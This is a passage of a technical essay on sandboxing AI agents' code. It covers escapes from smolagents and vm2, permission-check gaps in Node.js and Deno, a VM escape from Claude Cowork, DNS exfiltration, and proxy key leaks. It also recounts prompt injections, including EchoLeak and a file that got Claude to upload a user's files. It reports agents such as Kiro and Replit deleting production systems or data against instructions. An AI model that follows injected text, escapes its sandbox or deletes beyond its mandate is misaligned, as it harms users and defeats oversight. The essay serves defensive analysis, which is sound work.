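### The escapes from smolagents

smolagents allows much more of Python, and the escape from version 1.14.0, CVE-2025-5120, used modules and functions on its permitted list. According to NVD, version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw.

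In September 2025, the security company JFrog published another escape, CVE-2025-9959, which worked in smolagents versions before 1.21.0. The executor didn't fully check access to Python's internal attributes. A script could get one indirectly, by calling a method with the attribute's name as text, and then follow references to a class that starts programs. The attacker needed a prompt injection to make the agent write such a script. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) advises developers not to use the local executor at all, and suggests smolagents' WebAssembly executor as one alternative.

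### vm2's end and return

vm2 has the longest public record of any sandbox in this debate. In July 2023, after researchers found yet another escape, its maintainer Patrik Simek discontinued the project. The notice on vm2's package page said that it contained critical security issues and that nobody should use it in production. Many developers used it anyway. According to the news site BleepingComputer, weekly downloads of vm2 were still reaching a million around the start of 2026. Simek had revived the project in October 2025 with version 3.10.0, which fixed all the flaws known at that point.

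New ones followed within months. The first, CVE-2026-22709, involved promises, the objects that JavaScript uses for results that aren't ready yet. A script attaches a function to a promise, and the engine later calls that function with the result or an error. vm2 sanitised what these functions received from its own type of promise but, as OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) explains, not from the type that `async` functions return. A script could therefore receive an error object with its links to the host intact. vm2 already rewrote `catch` blocks to prevent this, but a script could still get the same object through a promise.

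In May, The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed twelve more critical flaws. One concerned prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects take properties they lack. vm2 gave scripts proxies for the host's prototypes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026), these proxies passed any changes on to the real prototypes, so a script could change how all the host's arrays behaved. Version 3.11.0 fixed this for the most common prototypes, but a later advisory found that scripts could still change the prototypes for binary data.

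Another of the twelve used WebAssembly, and OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes it as affecting only Node.js 25. A script could trigger an error and get the host's `process` object from it, with no help from the host program. vm2 rewrites `catch` blocks in JavaScript source, whereas a WebAssembly module consists of compiled instructions. At least two later escapes appeared on Node.js 26, one of them after a change in V8 undermined vm2's wrappers around promise methods. A sandbox that covers every path in one version of a language can become unsafe when its users upgrade the language, which is also how `rexec` failed.

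### Counting the 2026 advisories

*Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, a list kept by the software hosting company GitLab, has 45 entries for 2026. It omits most of the twelve flaws from May, so the real total is above 50. Vm2's return attracted attention, and researchers now have AI tools that help them search, so the high count doesn't mean that vm2 suddenly got worse. It does show that many ways out of the sandbox remained after a decade of use and a release that had fixed every known flaw.

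Sorting the 45 entries by what went wrong is more informative than the total, although the short descriptions leave some room for judgement:

| What failed | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about modules, files and settings | 23 | A developer forbade `fs`, but the script could still load `fs/promises` |
| Separation between the host's objects and the script's | 19 | The script received a host error with its links intact |
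| Limits on time, memory or asynchronous code | 3 | The script arranged for code to run after the timer had stopped |

At least eight of the entries describe a way around an earlier fix or a gap it left. One affects host objects that a developer has frozen. If such an object had a property with a setter (a function that runs when code assigns a value), the script could find the setter and call it directly. In August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) described another escape that got around a recent fix by adding one more layer of indirection to the same function call.

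### Modules that gave away too much

A perfect barrier between objects wouldn't have prevented most of the 23 entries about modules and settings. vm2's `NodeVM` gives the script a read-only proxy for each Node.js module on the developer's list. The script can't replace the module's functions, but it can still call them, and they run with the host's authority.

This made some harmless-looking modules dangerous. If a developer allowed only `crypto`, a script could use one of its functions to load a native library into the host process. `node:sqlite` could do the same through database extensions. According to an advisory from vm2, a script with access to the monitoring module `diagnostics_channel` could read the headers of web requests the host was handling, including other people's access tokens.

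Rules that excluded modules also had gaps. A script forbidden to load `http` and `net` could still make connections through internal modules such as `_http_client`. Before version 3.12.1, vm2's own list of dangerous modules omitted `child_process`, so a developer who allowed every module with a wildcard also allowed that one.

GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a vulnerability that affects versions up to 3.11.6 and has the maximum severity score of 10. The first example in vm2's instructions let a script load files from the project folder, which normally contains the installed copy of vm2. By default, vm2 loaded these files outside the sandbox, with Node's ordinary `require`. A script could therefore load the real vm2, create a second sandbox, and set its rules to allow starting programs.

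GitLab found the flaw with its own automated AI tools, and Simek fixed it in version 3.11.7. The fix blocks the attack GitLab reported, but developers who give scripts access to too large a folder may still be at risk. GitLab recommends permitting only the files a script needs and loading them inside the sandbox. For truly untrusted code, it recommends containers or separate processes instead of vm2.

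### Whether a stricter list is enough

Defenders of language sandboxes can reply that many of these failures came from listing what was forbidden, and that listing what was permitted would have prevented them. The hotel agent is evidence for this. Its list of forbidden names missed four that mattered, and the repaired version accepts only approved syntax.

smolagents' first escape is evidence against the reply, because the attack used only what was on the permitted list. So did the attack through `crypto`. A short list is no safer than the most powerful item on it, and that power can be hard to see. In the 2016 mailing list thread, D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Stinner's warning that the few names visible to a script can conceal a huge amount of code. Python's text type alone consisted of about 20,000 lines of C.

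An allowlist is therefore convincing only when someone can review everything on it, as with comparisons, arithmetic and probably a few short host functions.

### Hardened JavaScript and separate engines

Hardened JavaScript freezes prototypes and disables the `Function` constructor, which would close two of the paths that vm2 left open. These protections are built into the objects and apply however a script reaches them, whereas vm2 has to intercept each route separately. This advantage is inferred from the design, not from tests. Hardened JavaScript also doesn't protect a host that exposes too much. If a host program gave a compartment Node's `crypto` module, code in the compartment could presumably load a native library, as it could under vm2.

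The library isolated-vm, which vm2's discontinuation notice recommended, instead runs the script in a separate V8 isolate. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) quotes the security company Semgrep, which calls this approach a more solid foundation. The script has its own set of objects, so ordinary links between objects don't lead to the host unless the developer creates a connection. But the isolate shares a process with the host, so a memory flaw in V8 could be enough for the script to escape.

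### New and smaller interpreters

A new interpreter can avoid the problem of hidden paths by leaving out the code they lead to. In CPython, the code for opening files and starting programs is in memory even if a script has no name for it. Monty has no such code of its own, so a script can't reach an `os` module by following references between its objects.

The argument is older than language models. *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner, 2012) quotes a supporter of the sandbox in PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, who said that reviewers had far less code to check than in CPython, though it would still have bugs. Stinner agreed that PyPy's design looked better.

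PyPy's sandbox runs untrusted code in a separate process, using a special version of the interpreter. When the code tries to open a file, the interpreter writes the request to a pipe, and a trusted program at the other end decides what to do. The code can use all the language's features, because the security doesn't depend on hiding any of them.

The Python developer Nick Coghlan was more sceptical about small interpreters that share a process with the host. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he pointed out that even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, is hard to secure that way. The only sandboxes he trusted even remotely were those that the platform provided, such as Linux containers. His objection partly applies to Monty, because a flaw in its memory handling or in a host function could still expose the host's process, and each Python feature Pydantic adds gives reviewers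 more code to check.

Compiling CPython to WebAssembly, as Pyodide does, is a compromise between the two approaches. A script gets nearly all of Python, including all the routes that scripts used to escape pysandbox, but those routes end inside the WebAssembly module. A script that finds `os`, for example, gets a version that works on Pyodide's simulated file system.

Pyodide also has a bridge to JavaScript, however, because its developers built it for web pages, which Python code needs to change. In a browser, the bridge leads to objects that the browser already restricts. If a developer runs Pyodide in Node.js and leaves the bridge connected to Node's global objects, Python code can reach `process` and from there the user's files, without exploiting a flaw in WebAssembly or the Python interpreter. The two applications that withstood Liu and colleagues' attacks ran Pyodide in the user's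 browser, so we can infer little from their result about Pyodide running on a server.

Restricted CPython and vm2 can catch mistakes, but given their record, neither is a reasonable barrier against hostile code. The case is stronger for designs that remove the hidden paths, provided that the host exposes very little.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Counts of published flaws can't show whether the newer designs are secure. A sandbox may have few published flaws because it is strong or because few people have attacked it.

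A fair test would give skilled attackers with current AI tools the same time and the same goal for each design. The goal could be to read a file containing a random string, using a script that can call only two host functions, such as `read_sales` and `save_summary`. For each success, the researchers would record whether the attacker got through the interpreter or a host function. Otherwise, a badly written host function could make a good interpreter look weak.

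The researchers would also have to repeat the test whenever the language or its engine changed, since `rexec` and vm2 both failed after such changes. If Monty or a Hardened JavaScript compartment survived several years of testing, Coghlan's general distrust of in-process sandboxes would be hard to defend. Convenience and protection against mistakes would be the only remaining reasons to use these designs if attackers kept finding ways to escape through the interpreter itself.

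For a very small language, a proof could replace the test. Someone could show that every kind of expression Semantic Kernel's repaired filter permits can produce only data from the hotel records or the results of comparing that data. The proof would also have to cover the Python code that reads those records, because reading an attribute can run other code.

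## Do the checks cover every route to a file, a process or the network?

A sandbox inside an interpreter fails if a script finds one path between objects that the developer didn't close. Permission checks in a runtime can fail similarly. Suppose Alice lets the sales script read `sales.csv` but not change it, and Node.js raises an error when the script calls `fs.writeFile`. The file is safe only if Node.js also stops the script from changing it through any other function.

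Every route to a resource has to pass through the check, because hostile code can try all the routes and needs only one that is unchecked. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation.

Outer layers, such as a virtual machine, must also check every route. The routes out of a runtime are functions that lead to system calls, while those out of a virtual machine are the disks, network connections and services that the host shares with it.

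### Fourteen flaws in Node.js

From January to October 2026, the Node.js project fixed 14 flaws in its permission model. Three are listed in the January announcement, which Schaumann (2026) reposted in *NodeJS Security Releases (CVE-2025-55131, CVE-2025-55130, CVE-2025-59465, and others)*. Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), *Thursday, June 18, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) and *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) each list three more. A release on 21 October fixed another two, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *请立即更新：Node.js 发布最高严重级别高危安全更新*.

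The table sorts them by cause. IT之家 gives only one line on each of the October flaws, so their placement in the table is partly a guess.

| What went wrong | Flaws | Months of the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a function lacked the check that similar functions had | 5 | January, March (two), June, October |
| Local sockets escaped the network rule | 3 | January, March, June |
| The runtime wrote reports or trace files outside the permitted folders | 3 | June, July (two) |
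| The check handled links or compared paths wrongly | 3 | January, July, October |

Node.js rated two of the flaws high, two medium and ten low.

The first row is the largest because `fs` offers many operations in several forms. A script can wait for the result, supply a function to run later, or use a promise. It can also identify the file by its path or by an open descriptor. For example, `utimes` changes a file's timestamps by path and required write permission, but `futimes`, which does the same through a descriptor, lacked the check. A script with only read permission could therefore alter the timestamps, which could help it hide what it had done.

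Node.js fixed this in January by disabling `futimes` whenever the permission checks are on. In June, it had to fix `FileHandle.utimes()`, the promise version of the same operation. An earlier fix, for a flaw catalogued in 2024, similarly covered `fs.fchmod()` and `fs.fchown()`, which change a file's mode and ownership, but missed their promise versions. Node.js didn't fix those until March 2026.

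Another function, `fs.realpathSync.native()`, follows symbolic links and returns the full path of the file they lead to. It lacked the read check, so a script could find out which files existed outside its permitted folders, but not read them. The October release fixed a bypass through the related function `fs.realpathSync`.

### Local sockets, reports and links

A Unix domain socket connects two programs on the same machine, usually through a path in the file system instead of a network address. In Node.js 25, a script without `--allow-net` could connect to any local socket that the user's account could open (CVE-2026-21636). Docker uses a Unix domain socket, and a program that can connect to it can effectively control the machine, so this gap could be much more serious than its medium rating suggests.

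The January fix covered connecting to a socket. In March, Node.js added the missing check for scripts that create a socket and listen for other programs. In June, it fixed a flaw that let scripts start a local server without permission in Node.js 26, and attributed the flaw to an incomplete fix in January. NVD's *CVE-2026-21636 Detail* (2026) notes that the network permission was still experimental when Node.js disclosed the January flaw.

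Diagnostic reports and trace files are a less obvious route to the file system, because the runtime writes them itself without the script calling `fs`. Until June, a mistake in validating report paths let scripts get around the permission model. In July, Node.js fixed another flaw that let a script use a report to create or overwrite files outside its permitted folders, and a similar flaw involving trace logs. Node.js rated the flaws low severity, perhaps because a script has limited control over what these files contain, but overwriting a file still destroys its original contents.

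The symbolic link flaw, CVE-2025-55130, was one of the two that Node.js rated high severity. A script with access only to its current folder could combine folders and relative links to make a path that seemed to stay inside the folder but led out of it, letting the script read or write files elsewhere. Node.js now requires full permission to read and write files before a script can create a symbolic link. This closes the route, but it also prevents a program confined to one folder from creating harmless links within it.

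That fix doesn't affect links that were there before the script started, which Node.js still follows out of the permitted folders.

### How a shared prefix granted an extra file

In the other high-rated flaw, CVE-2026-58043, requests did go through the check, but it returned the wrong result. *CVE-2026-58043* (2026), by HeroDevs, which sells support for old versions of Node.js, traces the mistake to how Node.js stores permitted paths.

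Node.js keeps these paths in a radix tree, a data structure that stores the shared beginning of several pieces of text only once. A test that Node.js's developers published with the fix grants access to three files, `secret1`, `secret2` and `secret3`. If the files are in a folder called `/data`, the relevant part of the tree looks roughly like this:

```
/data/secret        shared beginning, not a permitted path
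├── 1               end of a permitted path
├── 2               end of a permitted path
└── 3               end of a permitted path
```

Node.js checks a request by following its path through the tree, and allows the request if the path ends at a point marked as permitted. For example, a request for `/data/secret2` follows the shared beginning to the branch `2`, which is marked as permitted.

The mistake happened when Node.js added a path that partly matched one already in the tree. It split the existing entry into a shared beginning and a branch, and marked the shared beginning as permitted too. If the folder also contained a file called simply `secret`, a request for that file ended at the shared beginning. Node.js found the mark and allowed the request, although nobody had granted access to the file. The same mistake could also allow unauthorized writes.

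HeroDevs says the mark exposed every path starting with the shared letters, but the published test checks only the file whose name is exactly those letters, so this wider claim is less certain. Even the narrow version of the flaw would help an attacker only if a valuable file happened to have the right name, because the attacker doesn't choose the permitted paths. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

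Users who listed individual files were more exposed than those who granted a whole folder, because a long list of similar names causes more splits. HeroDevs therefore advises granting folders. That would avoid the flaw in an old version of Node.js, but a grant for `/data` also gives access to `/data/secret`, so the advice helps only if the sensitive file is outside the granted folder. Updating Node.js is the better remedy.

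Even after the fix, the tree had another flaw, one of the two from October. The way Node.js looked up wildcards in it again granted too much access.

### Gaps that Node.js intends to keep

An up-to-date copy of Node.js still has unchecked routes, because the project considers some of them outside the permission model's purpose.

One is the use of file descriptors that are already open. A script can change a file's contents through such a descriptor, but it can't call `fsync` on the same descriptor to make sure the change has reached the disk.

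Another route is `node:sqlite`, which may reach files that `fs` can't. Node.js does stop the module from loading extensions while the permission model is on, which blocks one way to run native code from a database.

Node.js also doesn't check the signal that makes another process open its debugging interface, because it treats signals between processes as the operating system's responsibility.

By default, a new worker thread receives the same command-line flags as its parent, including the permission flags. But if the program specifies the worker's flags itself, even as an empty list, they replace the parent's. The Node.js project describes this difference as "intended, not a bypass". A developer who lets an agent's code start workers should assume that the code can choose their flags.

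A few flags, such as `--env-file`, make Node.js read a file before it sets up its permission model, so the permission rules don't apply to that read. This is harmless if the user chose the flags, but a host program shouldn't let a language model choose them.

Several Node.js announcements refer to the permission model's "intended security boundary", although the project's policy is that the model isn't a boundary against intentional misuse. Someone who reads only the announcements could easily conclude that a fully updated Node.js can safely run hostile code.

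### Similar flaws in Deno

Deno's security promises go further than those of Node.js, but its checks have had similar gaps. The clearest example is CVE-2026-49406, which affected programs that used an existing folder of npm packages (npm is the main public collection of JavaScript packages). Each package has a settings file that names the first file to load. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49406* (2026) explains that Deno didn't check that this file was inside the package. A malicious package could therefore name any file on the disk, and Deno would read it without checking whether `--allow-read` permitted it.

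The attack worked only if the user had installed the hostile package and the program loaded it. The Julia programming language distributes its own copy of Deno, and *JLSEC-2026-657*, an entry in Julia's security database, explains that this still counted as a vulnerability because Deno had presented a limited `--allow-read` as a hard boundary even for untrusted npm code. Node.js has no such guarantee for the packages it loads.

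Two other flaws arose because the same file name or network address can be written in more than one way. The letter "ö" can be a single character, or an "o" followed by a separate character for the dots. macOS treats the two spellings of a file name as the same, but Deno compared their bytes. A script could use the other spelling to open a file that `--deny-read` covered, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49401* (2026). Snyk's *Access Control Bypass Affecting deno package, versions <2.8.0* (2026) describes how a program could reach a site blocked by `--deny-net` if it wrote the site's address as a number in an unusual form.

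Lists of permitted names are safer here than lists of forbidden ones, because if a script spells a permitted name in an unfamiliar way, the worst result should be an unnecessary refusal. Snyk therefore recommends listing the sites a program may use rather than those it may not use.

Deno has also had the timestamp flaw. Julia's *Deno's --deny-write check does not prevent permission bypass* describes functions that changed a file's timestamps through an open file without checking for write permission, although the versions that took a path did check. OSV's *Deno's --deny-read check does not prevent permission bypass* (2025) reports the same problem with functions that return details about a file. Deno's developers wrote their runtime separately from Node.js and in another language, Rust, yet both runtimes lacked the check on nearly the same function. This suggests that the flaw comes more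 from the design, in which developers have to protect each function separately, than from one team's carelessness.

An older flaw in Deno shows that one permission can give a script others, even when the runtime checks the first correctly. Linux presents some information about a running process as special files. Julia's *Deno permission escalation vulnerability via open of privileged files* explains that before Deno 2.0, a script with access to the whole file system could read its environment variables from one of these files or write to its own memory through another. Writing to its own memory was equivalent to having every permission.

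### A virtual machine that shared the whole disk

Moving the boundary outside the runtime removes most of these problems. It doesn't matter which version of a function a script calls if none of the user's other files exist in its virtual machine. But someone still has to choose what the host shares with the virtual machine.

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI described SharedRoot, a way out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine on macOS. Users choose which folders Cowork may work in, and the account that runs the agent's commands can normally access only those. But according to The Hacker News, Cowork had connected the Mac's entire disk to the virtual machine with write access. Only the virtual machine's administrator account could open the disk.

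That made the security of the Mac's files depend on the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. The researchers used a flaw in that kernel to give the agent's ordinary account administrator rights. An ordinary account could reach the flawed code because the sandbox let it create user namespaces, a feature that many Linux sandboxes rely on. The agent could then read and write anything on the Mac that the logged-in user could, without triggering a permission request.

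A virtual machine is supposed to keep the host safe even after hostile code takes over everything inside, but this one had a route to the host's disk, so the researchers didn't need to break the hypervisor. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, so that an attacker who became administrator would find no others there, or at least making the rest read-only.

Accomplish AI estimates that the problem affected about 500,000 users. The Hacker News says at one point that it was patched, but also says Anthropic closed the researchers' report without issuing a fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running the agent in the cloud by default, but people who choose to run it on their own Mac are still exposed.

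### A closed network that answered name lookups

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs agents' code in isolated environments on Amazon's servers. Its sandbox mode was supposed to give code no network access. The security company BeyondTrust found that code could still look up the addresses of websites through the domain name system (DNS), according to The Hacker News.

Code can leak a secret by putting it in the domain names it looks up. An attacker who runs the DNS server for those names receives the secret and can send instructions back in the server's answers. BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use this channel to control Amazon's code interpreter and extract data. How much data was at risk depended on the access the customer had given the interpreter to Amazon's other services, such as file storage.

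BeyondTrust reported this to Amazon in September 2025. Amazon decided that the lookups were intended behavior rather than a defect. It advised customers who need complete isolation to use another mode, which runs the code in the customer's own private network, and to filter lookups with a DNS firewall.

This is close to Node.js's position on its documented gaps, but customers had more reason to misunderstand it. "No network access" sounds as if the code can't reach the network at all. If lookups are an exception, a developer needs to know that before putting private data in the environment.

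During tests in 2026, AI agents also reached real systems from environments that their operators had meant to close off. The Hacker News mentions one such case involving OpenAI's models.

### Whether fixing each flaw is enough

Supporters of runtime permissions can point out that Node.js fixed all 14 flaws and that most of them gave an attacker little. Changing a timestamp, for example, does less harm than reading a password file. The number of reports may also reflect how many people were looking for flaws. The kernel has flaws too, as the researchers who escaped from Cowork's virtual machine showed.

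The pattern of the fixes is less reassuring than their number. In seven of the 14 cases, the flaw was in a feature that Node.js had already repaired, or in a close relative of one:

| Earlier fix | Later flaw |
|---|---|
| File modes and ownership, callback functions | Promise versions (March) |
| Connecting to local sockets (January) | Listening on local sockets (March) |
| Connecting to local sockets (January) | Starting a local server in Node.js 26 (June) |
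| `futimes` (January) | `FileHandle.utimes()` (June) |
| Diagnostic reports (June) | Diagnostic reports again (July) |
| Shared prefixes in the radix tree (July) | Wildcards in the radix tree (October) |
| `fs.realpathSync.native()` (March) | `fs.realpathSync` (October) |

If developers could easily list all the routes to a resource, they would probably have closed more of these at the same time. The announcements credit 13 people with finding the 14 flaws, so they weren't all found by one unusually skilled researcher. Each new module that can reach a file or a network connection also adds routes that need their own checks.

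A memory flaw in the runtime can open a route that isn't on any list of functions. In October, Node.js fixed one in its native code for decompressing Brotli, a common compression format for web pages. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* explains that malformed data could corrupt the process's memory and potentially let an attacker run code. Node.js's `fetch` function decompresses Brotli data automatically, so a script could be exposed just by fetching a page from a malicious site it had permission to contact. The permission checks wouldn't cover the attacker's code, but kernel restrictions on the process would.

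Kernel enforcement has an advantage here because many functions lead to the same few operations. `utimes`, `futimes` and `FileHandle.utimes()` all rely on the kernel to change a file's timestamps. The `bwrap` command for the sales script makes the sales folder read-only, so the kernel blocks the change to `sales.csv` whichever function the script uses. It would also block a diagnostic report from overwriting that file.

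The kernel's list of routes isn't fixed either, though it's much shorter than a runtime's. io_uring gave programs a new way to open files, which older system call filters didn't cover. A network namespace doesn't block a Unix domain socket that the process can reach through a shared folder, so a sandbox needs another rule to block it.

A virtual machine can have an even shorter list, perhaps one folder and one network proxy, but a mistake there does more harm. A missing check on `futimes` exposes some timestamps, while the extra disk in Cowork's virtual machine exposed nearly everything its user had.

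Developers can look for such mistakes without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. They can act as administrator inside the virtual machine and try to reach the host's files, other programs on the host and an outside server, including through name lookups. In Cowork, that test would have shown that the Mac's whole disk was reachable before anyone had discovered the kernel flaw. A comparable test for Node.js would have to start with every function in the runtime.

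## How much control can an agent work under?

A sandbox with no unchecked routes still has to allow some requests, because the agent must be able to change some things to do its job. Alice's agent has to write `summary.txt`, so hostile code can write a false total there. Tighter rules allow less harm, but they also block more of the work users want done, and someone has to write the rules or answer the agent's requests for exceptions.

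### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space in a folder. The agent deletes a leftover temporary file and then, by mistake, a photo:

```
unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "cache/build.tmp", 0) = 0
unlinkat(AT_FDCWD, "photos/2011-08-14.jpg", 0) = 0
```

A system call filter can't read the paths, so it can't tell the two deletions apart. Landlock could treat the two subfolders differently, but only if someone had thought to write a rule for `photos`. If the user has made the whole folder writable, the rules allow both deletions.

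@IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes several incidents that Docker collected. In one, Claude Cowork deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. In another, an Amazon engineer asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro, which had an operator's permissions, deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it. The tool was down in China for 13 hours. An agent from Replit erased a production database even though its user had told it 11 times, in capital letters, not to change anything.

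Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a reason to publicise such stories. But an ordinary sandbox would have helped Amazon or the Replit customer only if it had kept the agent away from the production systems altogether.

Finer rules can prevent some of this. Cowork can connect a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting, although code with write access to a photo can presumably still overwrite it. The agent could also work on a copy of the folder, so that the user can check the changes before accepting them. That works well for photos and source code. For databases, Replit now automatically separates development from production.

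Permitted websites cause a similar problem. Cowork's virtual machine must be able to contact Anthropic's servers for the product to work. Anthropic describes an attack, reported by outsiders, that used this connection. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" during the attack. The network proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list of permitted sites.

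Anthropic concluded that allowing a site means allowing everything the site can do, including storing other users' files. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the key issued to that machine. This stops the reported attack, but hostile code with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

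The online version of Claude Code has a similarly specific rule for Git. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox holds only a limited login. A proxy outside the sandbox checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the branch configured for the task, and then adds the real login. A list of permitted sites couldn't restrict the agent to one branch. But a developer has to write such a proxy for each service and update it when the service changes.

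### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. For example, an assistant that reads a stranger's email to you may have access to private data that the stranger has no right to read. In 2025, researchers found that an email with carefully written instructions could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists this flaw, called EchoLeak, among the threats specific to agents.

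Copilot was allowed to read the data, so a check of its own permissions would have let it through. The system would have had to check on whose behalf Copilot was reading. If Copilot had handled the email's instructions with only the sender's rights, it would have found nothing private to send.

Object capabilities make this easier in ordinary programs, because the caller has to give the deputy a reference to the file, not just its name. With a language model, it's harder to tell where a request came from. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input, so when the model requests a file, the host program may be unable to tell whether the user or a web page prompted the request.

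### Stolen keys without an escape

Part of the sandbox can also be the confused deputy. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps the user's access keys outside, where a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-136998) that let an attacker get the keys from that proxy.

The flaw involved kits, which are packages containing an agent and its settings, often from third parties. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on BleepingComputer's, explains how it worked:

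1. A developer approved a kit, and Docker recorded which sites could receive the key.
2. The kit later received a malicious update that replaced one of those sites with the attacker's server.
3. On the next run, Docker checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic's, but didn't compare the new destination with the approved one.
4. The proxy added the real key to the request and sent it to the attacker without asking the developer.

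The log showed only an allowed connection, not that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator reading it would have had little reason to investigate.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. According to PCQuest, it affected 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, and was present from version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. The published findings don't confirm any widespread exploitation. Docker now compares the destination with the one the developer approved, and treats an approval without a destination as missing.

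Keeping keys out of the sandbox is still good advice, since the flaw was a missing comparison in the proxy. But the proxy then holds authority that hostile code could exploit, so it needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

Code that never escapes its sandbox can still use a key that the developer put there. Developers can attach a role to Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, and code running there then gets temporary keys for other Amazon services. In September 2026, BeyondTrust described two flaws in a helper function for installing packages, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. An attacker who could influence the package name could turn it into a shell command. The command stayed inside a Firecracker microVM but could read the role's keys. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed.

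BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need Amazon's services, and otherwise giving the role as few permissions as possible.

An experiment with decoy keys offers some support for narrow permissions. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic into 300 public Docker images, which are packaged copies of software. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, automated scanners used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and later emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. In a second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. The scanners may have preferred the unrestricted keys, so someone with only a restricted key might still try it.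 The speed of the first round also suggests that a person reading logs will usually be too late to protect a publicly leaked key.

### Deriving the rules from the program

One way to tighten rules without breaking a program is to work out from its code what it needs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *HODOR*, did this for Node.js applications on Linux. Their tool, Hodor, makes a list of permitted system calls for each application:

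1. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The map covers the application's JavaScript, Node.js's own modules and the compiled code beneath them.
2. It runs the application's tests and adds any calls that the map missed, such as those in code that the application builds from text. If the application starts other programs, Hodor uses strace to record their system calls too.
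3. It follows each function that the application can reach down to its system calls. For the sales script, it would follow `fs.readFile` through the binding and libuv to calls such as `open` and `read`.
4. It makes separate lists for the main thread and the thread pool, adds the calls that Node.js needs for itself, and has seccomp enforce both lists.

In tests on 168 packages with known flaws that let attackers run code or commands, Hodor allowed an average of 66 of Linux's 335 system calls, about a fifth. Thirty-nine packages needed only the 28 calls that Node.js itself makes on its main thread. The filters slowed the programs by less than 3%.

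The number of calls is a crude measure of danger, however. A program that can open files, write to them and connect to a server can do a lot of harm without the other 300 or so calls. Node.js uses `read` and `write` constantly, so no filter could block them. Hodor therefore also confined each application to its own folder and made the files there read-only. In the packages that let attackers run commands, it stopped 62.08% of the exploits the researchers call critical.

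Hodor broke only one other package, which contained Python scripts. Hodor couldn't analyse these scripts, so the filter blocked system calls the scripts needed. The remaining packages passed their tests, but those tests ran only about a third of the code, including dependencies.

### Code that nobody has written yet

Hodor's one failure shows why this method doesn't suit most agents. Hodor can make a list for the host program because that program's code exists before it runs. But the model writes its scripts during the task, in whatever language and with whatever packages it chooses. Pirch and colleagues found a similar problem with skills. The model chooses which tools to call as it works, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different runs.

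The host program could analyse each script just before running it, which would work for a short script that uses a few known modules. But Hodor needed test runs to find calls that its map had missed, and a newly written script has no tests. Running the script without restrictions to find those calls could allow the harm that the restrictions are meant to prevent. A command such as `npm install` would also download code that the analysis hadn't covered.

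Developers who want one list for every script therefore have to allow whatever any reasonable task might need, which is a lot for a coding agent. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that the first thing an agent does is change its environment by installing packages, modifying files and starting databases. He was explaining why Docker had built a stronger product than its ordinary containers, but agents that repair software do need to do these things.

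One way around the problem is to derive the rules from the task instead of the code. Totalling a month's sales requires reading one file and writing another, however the model writes the script. Agent libOS grants rights this way, but someone still has to translate each task into rights.

The second is to fix the set of possible system calls in advance. If the model's code runs in a small interpreter and can reach the outside only through `read_sales` and `save_summary`, all the system calls come from the interpreter and those two functions, which exist before the model writes any code. A tool like Hodor could in principle analyse them once, and no script that stayed within the interpreter could add a new call. This suits the sales task, but it wouldn't let an agent run a project's test suite.

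NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a few broad rules for coding agents. The company's security testers consider three mandatory: the agent can't connect to arbitrary sites, write outside its workspace, or write to configuration files anywhere. An agent can do most programming under these rules once someone has approved the package sites it needs. The rules don't protect other files in the workspace from the agent, so the user still needs a backup.

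### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation can leave an agent more freedom inside the sandbox, but it uses more time and memory. The table lists some published figures for this overhead. They come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the mechanisms. An empty cell doesn't mean the overhead is zero.

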